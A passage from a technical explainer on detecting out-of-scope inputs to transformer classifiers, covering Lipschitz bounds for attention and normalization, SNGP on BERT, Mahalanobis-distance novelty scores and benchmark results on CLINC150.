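The variance here is 2s²/3. With a = 1, the attention sublayer multiplies a small change by 1 when s is 1, by 67 when s is 10, and by 6,667 when s is 100. Spectral normalization cannot prevent this growth because it can hold a below 1, but a is still multiplied by the variance, which comes from the inputs.

Attention does have a Lipschitz constant on bounded inputs, and *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that a model's input space is finite and therefore bounded. Kim and colleagues accept that such a constant exists but warn that it may be too large to be useful. The theorem needs a factor below 1, and BERT's dimensions suggest that their concern is justified. Each token vector in BERT has 768 numbers, which layer normalization scales to an average square of about 1 (ignoring a learned rescaling), and BERT divides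 attention scores by 8. If half of the other tokens point in one direction and half in the opposite direction, attention can make a small change in one token 768/8 = 96 times as large, even when no weight matrix stretches anything.

That is a worst case, and it depends on how attention is distributed. The variance in the formula is weighted by attention, so it is close to zero when a token gives nearly all its weight to one other token. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) criticizes earlier bounds for using only the sizes of inputs and weights and ignoring the attention weights. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) reports that those bounds grow with both the length of the text and the size of the inputs.

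*LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) correctly concludes that SNGP's guarantees do not extend to attention, but this does not mean that attention merges different inputs. A sublayer that magnifies a difference 96-fold will usually push the two inputs apart. Merging requires g to cancel the difference carried by the skip connection, which attention can also do. If two tokens attend almost entirely to each other and the sublayer passes their values on unchanged, adding the skip connection makes each token's output approximately the sum of both. The inputs (3, 1) and (2, 2) then both end up close to (4, 4).

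### Attention based on distance

Kim and colleagues also propose a replacement, L2 attention, which computes the weights from distances instead of dot products:

weight of j for i ∝ exp(−‖x_i W_Q − x_j W_K‖² / √d)

W_Q and W_K are the query and key matrices, and d is the number of dimensions in each attention head. The change is enough only if W_Q and W_K are identical. Each token is then at distance zero from itself and always has the largest weight in its own attention, while the weights of distant tokens fall off so fast that they can no longer inflate the variance.

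The resulting bound grows roughly with the logarithm of the text's length. With 64 dimensions per head and every weight norm in the formula equal to 1, the bound is 7.4 for a text of 32 tokens and 15.6 for 512. Both values are far above 1, so Kim and colleagues divide the sublayer's output by the bound. The residual argument applies only after this division, with distance measured by the largest change in any coordinate.

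They used a language model that predicts the next character of newspaper text to test how much this worsens performance. The table gives the best test loss (lower is better) for models trained with a fixed learning rate.

| Layers | Dot-product attention | L2 attention | L2 attention divided by its bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.061 | 1.168 | 1.246 |
| 4 | 1.032 | 1.040 | 1.135 |
| 8 | 1.017 | 1.024 | 1.079 |
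| 16 | Training unstable | 1.027 | 1.029 |

L2 attention alone reduces performance only slightly. The version with a guarantee needs 16 layers to match four layers of dot-product attention, but at this fixed learning rate, it trains stably at depths where dot-product attention fails.

A further experiment by Kim and colleagues comes closer to testing for feature collapse. They tried to recover a residual attention block's inputs from its outputs by successive approximation. They succeeded with L2 attention when they scaled down its output enough, but failed with dot-product attention. As they recognize, the failure is only a hint of collapse, because the procedure can fail even if every output has a unique input.

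None of this helps someone who starts from an existing checkpoint. BERT's weights were trained with dot-product attention, and a different formula would change what they compute.

### Layer normalization and pooling

Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a token vector's entries from each entry and divides by √(σ² + ε), where σ² is the variance of the entries and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. It then applies a learned scale and shift. Before that step, the vectors (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13) both become about (−1.22, 0, 1.22), and (10, 20, 30) becomes almost the same vector.

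BERT applies normalization after the skip connection has rejoined the main path, so no unnormalized copy of the input bypasses it. The lower bound for this step is therefore exactly zero. The damage may be small in practice, since normalization removes only the mean and the length and leaves the other 766 of 768 dimensions unchanged. But if two messages differ only in those two quantities, the difference disappears.

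Many later transformers normalize inside the residual branch instead. This leaves the skip connection as an identity map, but it makes normalization part of g, which must have a small Lipschitz constant. Kim and colleagues prove that layer normalization is Lipschitz, with a bound proportional to 1/√ε. In BERT, ε = 10⁻¹², so 1/√ε is a million. Stretching on this scale happens only when the numbers in a token vector are nearly all equal. That is unusual, but the guarantee has to cover the unusual inputs a novelty detector is meant to catch.

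The classifier then needs one vector for the whole message, so the last step reduces a 32-token message from 32 × 768 = 24,576 numbers to 768. If this step averages the token vectors, moving one token by v and another by −v leaves the result unchanged. If it takes only the classification token's vector, it loses everything that attention has not already copied into that vector. No continuous mapping from 24,576 dimensions to 768 can have a positive lower bound across all real-valued inputs.

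Liu and colleagues reply that a large reduction in dimension can still approximately preserve distances. This is a standard mathematical result for a limited set of points. For example, a suitable random projection to 768 dimensions can keep all the squared distances among 10,000 messages within 40% of their original values. But fine-tuning trains BERT only to keep what separates the labels, so the result for random projections does not cover it.

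### What the bound is worth after 24 sublayers

If all these obstacles were gone and each of the 24 branches had a Lipschitz constant of α, the network would multiply distances by a factor between (1 − α)²⁴ and (1 + α)²⁴.

| α | Lower factor | Upper factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 6 × 10⁻³² | 9 × 10⁶ |
| 0.5 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 17,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 9.8 |
| 1/24 | 0.36 | 2.7 |

At α = 0.95, two messages that start 10 units apart could end 6 × 10⁻³¹ units apart without violating the bound. 32-bit floating-point numbers near 1 are spaced about 10⁻⁷ apart, so a computer would store the two embeddings as the same vector. At this α, the theorem therefore rules out feature collapse only in exact arithmetic, not in 32-bit computation.

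Even α = 0.95 is harder to reach than the recommended settings imply. A feed-forward sublayer contains two weight matrices with an activation function between them. BERT uses GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU whose maximum slope is 1.1289. If spectral normalization limits the norm of each matrix to 0.95, the bound for the branch is 0.95 × 0.95 × 1.1289 = 1.02, which is slightly too large for the theorem to apply.

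The last row of the table suggests a solution. *LipsFormer* (2023), a vision transformer built from Lipschitz components, multiplies each residual branch by one over the number of branches. If κ is the largest Lipschitz constant of any branch before this scaling, the whole network stretches distances by at most e^κ, however deep it is. By the same reasoning, a deep network shrinks distances to no less than about e^−κ times their original size. Depth alone therefore doesn't prevent a transformer from preserving distances. But the scaling limits how much any one layer can change its input, and the model must be trained with it from the start.

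### What SNGP constrains in BERT

Liu and colleagues tried to meet the condition in only one part of BERT, the pooler. They applied spectral normalization, with a bound of 0.95, to its weight matrix, which holds about 590,000 of the model's 110 million weights, or half of one percent. They report that they left the transformer layers alone because pretraining to predict hidden words had already made BERT's representation good at preserving input distance, and further regularization might harm both accuracy and calibration. They give no figures to support this explanation.

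In SNGP, residual connections supply the lower bound of the bi-Lipschitz condition and spectral normalization supplies only the upper bound, according to the tutorial *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023). The pooler has no residual connection. *Scalable Neural Network Kernels* (2023) describes it as a square linear layer followed by tanh, so it computes tanh(Wh + b). Applying spectral normalization to the pooler caps the largest singular value of W, which limits how far the pooler can spread embeddings apart but doesn't stop it from merging them, since even a matrix of zeros would satisfy the constraint.

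The cap might still help indirectly by keeping inputs out of tanh's flat regions, which is a different mechanism from the one in the theorem. Tanh is steep near zero and flat far from it, so large inputs all come out close to 1 or −1. If the entries of the incoming vector h have a root mean square of about 1, a cap of 0.95 keeps the root mean square of Wh at or below about 0.95, where tanh still has a slope of 0.45. A matrix that stretches three times as far could push typical inputs to 2.85, where the slope is 0.013 and differences between inputs nearly vanish.

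Normalizing all of BERT's layers is possible. *Pruning Redundant Mappings in Transformer Models via Spectral-Normalized Identity Prior* (2020) applied spectral normalization to the weights of every attention and feed-forward sublayer to find sublayers to delete. The normalized model could lose more parameters than the original BERT at the same accuracy. However, its weights were normalized during both pretraining and fine-tuning, whereas Liu and colleagues started with a pretrained checkpoint. Shrinking a trained network's weights disturbs what it has learned, so this result is compatible with their concern about accuracy.

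### Distance between tokens and distance in meaning

Liu and colleagues want input distance to reflect how similar two sentences are in meaning, and explicitly not how many tokens they differ by. But the residual proof uses the distance between the vectors that enter the first layer, which encode the token at each position.

| Pair of messages | Words in common | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "book a flight" and "do not book a flight" | "book", "a", "flight" | Opposite |
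| "book a flight" and "reserve a plane ticket" | "a" | Nearly the same |

A request and its negation are close in word-level edit distance, while a request and its paraphrase can be far apart. A network that preserved this distance would map the request close to its negation and far from its paraphrase, so a good encoder has to distort it.

The distance between the input vectors does not even reflect the number of words edited. Adding "do not" at the start moves every other word two places to the right, so "book" now lines up with "do", "a" with "not" and "flight" with "book". The two messages then have no word in common at any position, and the distance between their vectors can be large though only two words were added. Adding the two words at the end would not move the others.

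Tokens are also discrete, so the smallest change to a text replaces, adds or deletes a whole token. An image, by contrast, can change imperceptibly, and an upper Lipschitz bound ensures that its embedding then barely moves. Since the number of possible texts up to a given length is finite, an upper constant always exists, and a lower one does too unless two texts have exactly the same embedding. Showing that these constants exist is therefore not very informative about a language model. Only their size matters, and it depends on the choice of distance.

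Another option is to treat the pretrained embedding as the input. The condition then requires fine-tuning and the pooler to keep the distances that pretraining established. This comes closest to the reasoning of Liu and colleagues, but it replaces a mathematical guarantee with an empirical assumption about pretraining. Fine-tuning may also change those distances, because it adjusts all of BERT's layers and SNGP constrains none of them.

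Distance preservation can at least be measured. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) draws 20,000 random pairs of inputs, keeps the closest quarter, and calculates how well their ranking by input distance agrees with their ranking by feature distance. Its design also separates the effect of distance preservation from the general regularizing effect of smaller weights, since either could explain an improvement. The paper examines this because SNGP's uncertainty had a correlation of 0.65 with the benchmark's reference values, compared with 0.38 for deep kernel learning, which also has a Gaussian-process layer. An equivalent test for text could replace input distance with human ratings of how similar two sentences are in meaning.

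### Transformers trained with enforced bounds

The strongest attempt to control a transformer's Lipschitz constant during training comes from Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*. They removed layer normalization and divided GELU by 1.1289, so that its slope never exceeds 1. They divided attention scores by the number of dimensions per head instead of its square root, which makes attention 1-Lipschitz if the token vectors are no longer than a set length. In place of x + g(x), each residual block computes a weighted average:

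(N − 1)/N · x + 1/N · g(x)

If g has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the block. The paper focuses on this upper bound, but the block also has a lower bound: the distance between two outputs is at least 1 − 2/N times the distance between their inputs, where N is the number of layers. With N = 24, a stack of 24 such blocks preserves at least 0.12 of the original distance, far more than 6 × 10⁻³².

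They also constrain the weights after every training step. One of their methods, spectral soft cap, lowers the large singular values of a matrix and barely changes the small ones. In the earlier example, where spectral normalization cut the smaller stretch from 1 to 0.317, an ideal cap would leave it at 0.95. The method relies on Muon, an optimizer whose updates have a known maximum spectral norm, so the cap can cancel exactly as much growth as an update might cause.

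A model with 2 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 2 predicted 60% of tokens correctly on Shakespeare's text. Its loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a larger standard model that may have been poorly tuned. The Lipschitz constraint hurt performance much more in a model with 145 million parameters on text from the internet.

| Model with 145 million parameters | Lipschitz bound | Next-token accuracy | Largest activation |
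|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | None | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Weight norms up to 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Weight norms up to 8, soft cap | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| Weight norms up to 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |

The model in the last row also trained on four times as much text as the standard one. A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is too large to rule out anything that could happen in practice. It is also a worst case, calculated by multiplying the largest possible stretch of every layer, and the small activations suggest that the network operates far below it. Newhouse and colleagues also found the constraints useful for training without layer normalization, because the same architecture failed to train when it had neither.

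The model with a bound of 10 is the most relevant to novelty detection because its weight norms are small enough to make the lower bound meaningful, but it predicts barely half as many tokens correctly as the standard transformer. Newhouse and colleagues did not report how well any of these models detects OOD inputs. They tested robustness on small image classifiers, using adversarial changes, which are tiny alterations designed to cause errors. Of two classifiers with about 45% accuracy, the one with a bound of 15 withstood larger alterations than the one with a bound of 7,619. This result is evidence about the upper bound, but detecting unfamiliar inputs depends at least as much on the lower bound.

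Research in 2026 has continued in other directions. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) studies which functions these transformers can represent, and describes the practical work as mainly about certified robustness, meaning proofs that small input changes cannot alter a prediction. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) reports that a Lipschitz-constraining optimizer helps language models learn "impossible" languages, which are artificial languages with rules unlike any human language's, and attributes the gain to stability. It is still unknown whether an enforced bound would help a language model recognize unfamiliar text.

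## How does the Mahalanobis distance score the novelty of an embedding?

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a new embedding lies from the mean of the training embeddings, relative to their spread in each direction. It requires no change to the model, so it avoids the difficulty of constraining a transformer. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) used it to detect unfamiliar images with ordinary trained classifiers. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues, 2021) applied it to transformers that classify requests to dialogue systems.

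### From embeddings to a score

For the bank's chatbot, the procedure starts once fine-tuning is over. A program passes every training message through the model and stores the embedding z that enters the last layer. It averages the embeddings for each service to get a class mean μ_c. Then it subtracts from every embedding the mean of its own class and pools the differences from all classes into one covariance matrix:

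S = average over training messages of (z − μ_c)(z − μ_c)ᵀ

The diagonal of S holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries describe how pairs of coordinates vary together. A new message gets the score

M(z) = smallest value over all classes c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Multiplying by the inverse of S divides the squared deviation in each direction by the usual variance in that direction. The program flags the message if M exceeds a threshold, which it can set using only held-out familiar messages.

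The two training clusters from the earlier table are centred on (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and we assume a variance of 1 in every direction. The embedding (2, 1000) then scores a million, although softmax gave it the same confidence as a typical request. The embedding (20, 0) scores 324, and the midpoint (0, 0) scores only 4. Unlike SNGP's variance, which soon levels off, the Mahalanobis distance keeps growing, so it can rank inputs that are all far from the training data.

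If the bank starts to offer mortgages, the program can add the new class by computing a fourth mean and updating S. Lee and colleagues show that this method can extend a classifier without retraining the network.

The plain distance was only partly successful in their tests. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and used pictures of house numbers as the unfamiliar inputs. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the plain distance detected 55% of the house numbers. The maximum softmax probability detected 32%, and ODIN, which adjusts both the input and the softmax temperature, detected 87%. Two additions raised the distance's detection rate to 96%. One shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the distance, which widens the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images. The other combines the scores of all layers, using weights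 learned from validation examples. Text tokens are discrete, so they can't be shifted slightly in this way, and a bank may have no unfamiliar examples for learning the weights. Podolskiy and colleagues use the plain distance for text.

### The term that softmax discards

The score has a probabilistic meaning if each class of embeddings follows a Gaussian distribution with mean μ_c and covariance S. In D dimensions, the log-density of an embedding is then

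log p(z | c) = −½ (z − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ_c) − ½ log det S − ½ D log 2π

The last two terms are the same for every class and every embedding, so the class with the smallest squared distance has the highest density. Ranking messages by M therefore orders them from most to least probable under their best class.

Expanding the first term shows how the score relates to an ordinary classifier:

−½ (z − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ_c) = μ_cᵀ S⁻¹ z − ½ μ_cᵀ S⁻¹ μ_c − ½ zᵀ S⁻¹ z

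The first part on the right is a weight vector multiplied by the embedding, and the second is a constant for the class. Together they form a logit. Only the third part grows with the embedding's length in every direction, including directions parallel to the decision boundary. But it does not depend on the class, so it cancels when softmax divides by the sum over classes. A softmax classifier and a Mahalanobis score can thus come from the same Gaussian model, but only the score keeps the part that reflects distance from the data.

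Lee and colleagues infer that the embeddings of a softmax classifier might be Gaussian too. The inference is weak, because multiplying all the class densities by the same function of z leaves the class probabilities unchanged, so many other distributions also produce softmax probabilities. They do have some evidence, since assigning each image to the nearest class mean was about as accurate as using the softmax layer. In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) call the shared covariance implausible. Softmax separates classes largely by angle, so the clusters stretch outward along different rays and cannot all have the same shape.

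The embeddings of a class may form more than one cluster. For example, a bank's lost-card messages could fall into two clusters, one about theft and one about cash machines that kept the card. The class mean then lies between the clusters, where there may be no messages, but an embedding at that point still gets 0, the lowest possible novelty score.

In high dimensions, a score of 0 is unusual even if the embeddings are perfectly Gaussian. In 768 dimensions, the squared distances of familiar messages from their class mean average 768, with a standard deviation of 39. An embedding exactly at the mean scores 0, almost 20 standard deviations below that average. Practically no real message would land there, but a detector that flags only large distances will treat such an embedding as familiar.

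The score also gives no guarantee against feature collapse, because it depends entirely on the distinctions that training happens to leave in the embedding.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Principal components are the perpendicular directions along which data vary independently, in the sense of having no correlation. Measured along them, the squared Mahalanobis distance is a simple sum:

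(z − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ_c) = y₁²/λ₁ + y₂²/λ₂ + … + y_D²/λ_D

Here y_i is the deviation from the mean along component i, and λ_i is the variance of the training data along it.

Suppose a task's embeddings have mean (0, 0) and a variance of 4 along the first coordinate and 0.25 along the second. The embeddings of a broad background set of other text have the same mean but a variance of 4 along both coordinates. The relative Mahalanobis distance of an embedding is its squared distance to the task minus its squared distance to the background.

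| Embedding | Euclidean distance | Squared distance to task | Squared distance to background | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 16 | 1 | 15 |
| (6, 0) | 6 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The first two embeddings, (2, 0) and (0, 2), are equally far from the mean by Euclidean distance. But (2, 0) is one standard deviation away, in a direction where the task's messages vary a lot, while (0, 2) is four standard deviations away, in a direction where they hardly vary. The background has little effect on how these two compare.

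It matters much more for (6, 0), which is three standard deviations from both means. Few messages of any kind have such an embedding, yet its relative distance is 0, the same as that of the mean. The relative distance measures whether an input fits the task worse than it fits the background, so an input that fits both equally badly, as garbled text might, can be scored as familiar.

### Which directions reveal novelty?

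Kamoi and Kobayashi used the sum over components to show that most of the information useful for detecting novelty came from directions that barely matter for classification. Their network for CIFAR-10 had 512-dimensional embeddings. A simple classifier was 94.1% accurate using only the nine components with the most variance, the same as with all 512, but only 20.5% accurate using the other 503. For detecting house numbers, a partial Mahalanobis distance, which sums over chosen components only, had an AUROC of 0.94 on the low-variance components and 0.88 on the top nine.

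This suggested that the class labels might be unnecessary. The marginal Mahalanobis distance fits one mean and one covariance to all the training data, so it also works for unlabelled text, and it matched the original score at 0.94 in the same test. On intent data, Podolskiy and colleagues found little difference between the original, partial and marginal versions, though all three far outperformed Euclidean distance. The marginal version's performance fell the least when they reduced the training data.

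However, house numbers look nothing like the photographs in CIFAR-10. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) studied harder cases, such as a network trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and shown similar photographs from CIFAR-10. In that case, the marginal distance had an AUROC of 0.53, barely above chance, and the original Mahalanobis distance had 0.75. Only the 120 components with the most variance separated the two datasets. The remaining components had similar values for both datasets but made up much of the sum.

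In a simulation by Ren and colleagues, uninformative dimensions hid a clear signal from the Mahalanobis distance. They drew points in 1,024 dimensions from two classes that differed only in the first dimension, and placed the unfamiliar points eight standard deviations beyond the class means in that dimension. The shift adds 64 to the squared distance. But the squared distance of a familiar point averages 1,024, with a standard deviation of about 45, so the two groups overlap, and the AUROC was 0.83. The relative distance separated them perfectly because the other 1,023 dimensions contribute equally to both of its terms and cancel.

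Their background was the same training data without its labels, rather than a separate body of text. The covariance of the whole dataset equals the shared within-class covariance plus the covariance of the class means. The means of K classes span at most K − 1 directions, and outside those directions (after rescaling by the within-class spread) the two distances are identical. For the bank's three services, the relative distance therefore depends on only two combinations of the 768 coordinates. It suits inputs that resemble the known classes but fall between or beyond them. It can miss inputs that are unusual in ways unrelated to the labels, and Kamoi and Kobayashi found that most of the evidence for very different images was of this kind. A separate background set does not impose this limit.

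The benefit of the relative distance also depends on training. With a pretrained BERT that had seen no task labels, it raised the AUROC on unsupported requests to an assistant from 0.75 to 0.92. After fine-tuning, both distances reached 0.98. Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning removes many features unrelated to the labels, leaving less for the background to cancel. But on bacterial DNA, the ordinary distance's AUROC with a BERT-style model peaked at 0.77 early in fine-tuning and ended at 0.56, even though accuracy improved. The relative distance ended at 0.72.

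### Separate covariances and nearest neighbours

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (DDU; Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) fits a Gaussian with its own covariance to each class, rather than assuming that all classes have the same shape. It then adds up the densities, weighting each class by its share of the training data. The term ½ log det S now differs between classes, so it can no longer be left out. Suppose one class has a variance of 4 along a line and another has a variance of 0.25. A point half a unit from both means has a smaller squared Mahalanobis distance to the broad class (0.06 against 1) but a higher density under the narrow one.

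DDU uses this density only to measure novelty. According to the summary in *probly* (2026), low density indicates epistemic uncertainty, and the entropy of the softmax output measures aleatoric uncertainty. So an ambiguous banking message can have high entropy without counting as novel.

Mukhoti and colleagues' method, DDU, also applies spectral normalization during training, as SNGP does, but it keeps the ordinary softmax layer and fits the Gaussians afterwards. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, DDU had an AUROC of 0.98 on images of house numbers, and SNGP had 0.94. On CIFAR-100, whose images are more similar to CIFAR-10, both had 0.91. These results suggest that a Gaussian-process layer may add little once the embeddings are good, at least for image networks with residual connections.

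Nearest-neighbour scores make no assumption about the shape of a class. They measure the distance from a new embedding to its k-th closest training embedding, where k is a small number chosen in advance. In the lost-card example, an embedding between the two clusters would score as unfamiliar because no training embedding is close to it. However, the program has to store and search the training embeddings, whereas for the Mahalanobis distance it only has to store a few means and one matrix.

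Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, note that common versions of the search first scale every embedding to length one, which makes it equivalent to using cosine similarity. The squared distance between two such vectors a and b is 2 − 2 cos(a, b), so it depends only on the angle between them. But the search doesn't divide by the variance, so it treats all directions alike and loses the difference between (2, 0) and (0, 2) in the worked example.

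### Estimating a covariance matrix from limited data

A covariance matrix for embeddings with 768 coordinates has 295,296 distinct entries to estimate. CLINC150, a dataset of requests to an assistant, has only 100 training examples for each of its 150 classes. A hundred embeddings vary in at most 99 directions around their mean, so a covariance matrix estimated from one class has zero variance in at least 669 directions and cannot be inverted. Pooling all the classes solves this problem, which is a practical reason to share one covariance matrix even when it describes the individual classes badly.

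An estimated covariance matrix can be invertible and still give unreliable distances. Suppose we estimate the mean and covariance of a 768-dimensional Gaussian from 1,000 embeddings drawn from it. The squared distances of those embeddings average exactly 768, whatever the true covariance is. New embeddings from the same Gaussian average about 3,300, because the estimate fits random variation in the original sample. With 15,000 training embeddings, new ones average about 810. When data are scarce, a threshold set on the training messages could reject nearly every new customer's message, so the held-out messages are essential for setting it.

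Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022) found in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* that the embeddings of fine-tuned BERT and of RoBERTa, a similar model pretrained on more text, had variances as small as 10⁻¹² in some directions. A deviation of only 0.001 in such a direction adds a million to the squared distance. They also found outliers among the training embeddings, which pull the mean toward themselves and inflate the covariance.

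Robust density estimation addresses these faults one at a time. Kernel principal component analysis, a nonlinear way of finding the main directions of variation, reduces each embedding to 100 numbers. The minimum covariance determinant method then looks for the most compact subset containing, by default, slightly more than half of the training points, and estimates the mean and covariance from it.

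Yoo and colleagues tested the method on adversarial text, where an attacker replaces words to change the classifier's answer but keep the meaning. For BERT on short sentences from film reviews, the AUROC against one common attack was 0.80 with the ordinary estimate, 0.86 after the reduction to 100 numbers, and 0.88 when the robust covariance was added. The full method had the highest AUROC in 29 of 30 combinations of dataset, attack and model. These gains may not carry over to OOD text, because an altered review differs from an input such as a question about the weather.

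Kamoi and Kobayashi found low-variance directions the most useful for detection. A deviation in such a direction is informative if familiar inputs really are consistent there, but a tiny variance can also be an artefact of a small sample or of rounding. The inverse covariance gives the direction a very large weight in either case.

### Layers and tokens

Most text detectors use the last layer, but fine-tuning fits that layer most directly to the labels, and earlier layers may retain distinctions it has lost. In *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022) tested several ways of combining layers. They also compared the Mahalanobis distance with a score based on data depth, which measures how central a point is within a cloud. To compute this score, they project the embeddings onto many random directions and, in each direction, take the smaller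 of the shares of training points on either side of the new point. The average of these smaller shares is near 0.5 for a central point and near 0 for a remote one.

The table shows AUROC averaged over 1,440 configurations, which cover four training datasets, eight OOD datasets, three encoders, and different random seeds and stages of fine-tuning.

| Embedding | Mahalanobis distance | Data depth |
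|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| All layers, joined end to end | 0.904 | 0.961 |
| All layers, averaged | 0.812 | 0.970 |
| Logits | 0.717 | 0.824 |

The earlier layers contain useful information, since including them improves the depth score, but including them makes the Mahalanobis distance perform worse. Joining the 12 layers of BERT produces 9,216 numbers, which makes the covariance much harder to estimate, but averaging the layers hurts performance more, even though it keeps the number at 768. Colombo and colleagues suggest that the combined embeddings are too far from Gaussian. Which score is better depends on the dataset. For a classifier of question types, the Mahalanobis distance on the last layer had an AUROC of 0.99, against 0.98 for depth on averaged layers. For short film-review sentences, the Mahalanobis distance had 0.86 and depth had 0.94.

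Another option is to use a single intermediate layer. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) normalizes that layer's embeddings and reduces their dimension before fitting a Gaussian to each class, which avoids estimating a large covariance matrix.

The choice of tokens can also change the score. If token vectors vary independently around a common mean, the average of 5 tokens has ten times the variance of the average of 50, so a 5-token message would typically have ten times the squared distance of a 50-token one. Tokens in a real message are correlated, which weakens the effect, but a detector that averages them could still score a message as novel just because it is short.

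BERT's pooler causes a different problem, because its tanh function can leave a coordinate with hardly any variance. If a coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.001 in the training data, a shift of 0.01 in that coordinate adds 100 to the squared distance. Using the classification token's vector from before the pooler avoids both problems.

### The effect of embedding length

Two embeddings that point in the same direction can get very different scores if their lengths differ. With the variances of 4 and 0.25 from the worked example and the class mean moved to (2, 0), the embedding (0, 2) has a squared distance of 17, while (0, 0.5), a quarter as long, has a squared distance of 2. If unfamiliar inputs tend to have short embeddings, many of them will score too low to be flagged as novel.

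Müller and Hein found this pattern in image classifiers. In a Gaussian model with many dimensions, the embeddings of one class should all have nearly the same length. In a SwinV2 vision transformer, the lengths varied far more, both within and between classes. Long embeddings got high novelty scores and short ones got low scores, whether or not the images were familiar. This also explained why the Mahalanobis distance failed to flag some plain or single-coloured images, which activate the network only weakly and so have short embeddings.

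Müller and Hein's remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides every embedding by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distance. In the example, (0, 2) and (0, 0.5) both become (0, 1) and get the same score. They tested it on 44 models trained to classify ImageNet photographs, using five OOD datasets. The table gives the average false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, where lower is better.

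| Model | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 41.6% | 26.7% |
| DeiT3-B | 39.8% | 32.5% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 25.0% | 21.0% |
| ViT-B, trained with the "augreg" recipe | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| Average of 44 models | 42.5% | 34.9% |

Normalization helped 41 of the 44 models. Two of the three exceptions used the augreg training recipe, and their embedding lengths were already close to those a Gaussian model predicts. The relative distance improved less, from 41.8% to 38.9% on average. Nearest-neighbour search also uses normalized embeddings but averaged a worse 48.9%, so the covariance still contributes a good deal beyond the effect of discarding length.

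All these models classify images, and the size of the gain for text is uncertain. Layer normalization does not rule out a gain, because its learned rescaling can make embedding lengths vary again, and vision transformers use it too. In a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on CLINC150, Podolskiy and colleagues found that the lengths of the class means varied by less than 2%, so Mahalanobis++ would have little difference in length between classes to correct. A developer can check a particular text model with little effort by plotting the lengths of held-out embeddings against their scores.

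## Which methods best detect out-of-scope requests in intent classification?

Intent classification assigns a user's request to one of the services that a system offers, as the bank's chatbot does. A request is out of scope if no service covers it. Most of the evidence comes from CLINC150, a dataset of short requests to an assistant. It covers 150 intents in ten domains and also includes out-of-scope requests. Podolskiy and colleagues train on 15,000 in-scope requests, 100 for each intent, and test on 4,500 in-scope and 1,000 out-of-scope ones. Random guessing on this test set gives an AUPR of 0.18.

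CLINC150 has several versions. *Agentic Clustering* (2026), a study of automatic text grouping, uses the "plus" version and points out that earlier work on grouping discarded the out-of-scope requests. The plus version also includes 250 out-of-scope examples for training, which makes the problem partly supervised. Two results reported on CLINC150 may therefore measure performance on different tasks.

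### SNGP on BERT

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller BERT model on in-scope requests only, and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds.

| Version of BERT | AUROC | AUPR | Calibration error (ECE) | Time per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.897 | 0.757 | 0.024 | 10.4 ms |
| Spectral normalization only | 0.922 | 0.733 | 0.037 | 17.4 ms |
| Gaussian-process layer only | 0.941 | 0.831 | 0.075 | 18.9 ms |
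| Both (SNGP) | 0.969 | 0.880 | 0.014 | 17.4 ms |
| Ensemble of ten plain models | 0.964 | 0.862 | 0.013 | 84.5 ms |

When comparing a random in-scope request with a random out-of-scope one, the plain model ranked the pair wrongly about 10% of the time, and SNGP about 3%. SNGP matched the ensemble in a fifth of the time. DUQ, the method with a gradient penalty, took 15.6 ms, slightly less than SNGP, but its AUPR was only 0.806 and its calibration error was 0.059.

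Neither half of SNGP worked alone on the two moons, but here each half raises the AUROC by itself, by 0.025 and 0.044. Together they raise it by 0.072, which is close to the sum, but the closeness may be luck because the AUROCs vary by 0.01 to 0.02 between seeds. Either half alone makes calibration worse than in the plain model, and only the combination improves it. Spectral normalization alone also lowers the AUPR slightly. It is applied only to BERT's pooler, so the distance-preserving theorem cannot explain its effect.

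The calibration figures are hard to interpret because Liu and colleagues calculate them on in-scope and out-of-scope requests together, and an out-of-scope request has no correct label. If each out-of-scope request counts as an error, the plain model's accuracy on a test set of 4,500 in-scope and 1,000 out-of-scope requests is about 79%, and an ECE of 0.024 requires its average confidence to be at most 81%. If the model was well calibrated on the in-scope requests, its average confidence on the out-of-scope ones would have to be about 13%, which seems too low for an AUROC of 0.897. They may have treated out-of-scope requests in some other way. The ranking of the models is probably more informative than the values.

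Spectral normalization alone raised inference time from 10.4 to 17.4 ms, which is odd because it changes only the values of the weights and should not slow down a trained model. The increase more likely comes from the software than from the method.

### The same benchmark without changing the model

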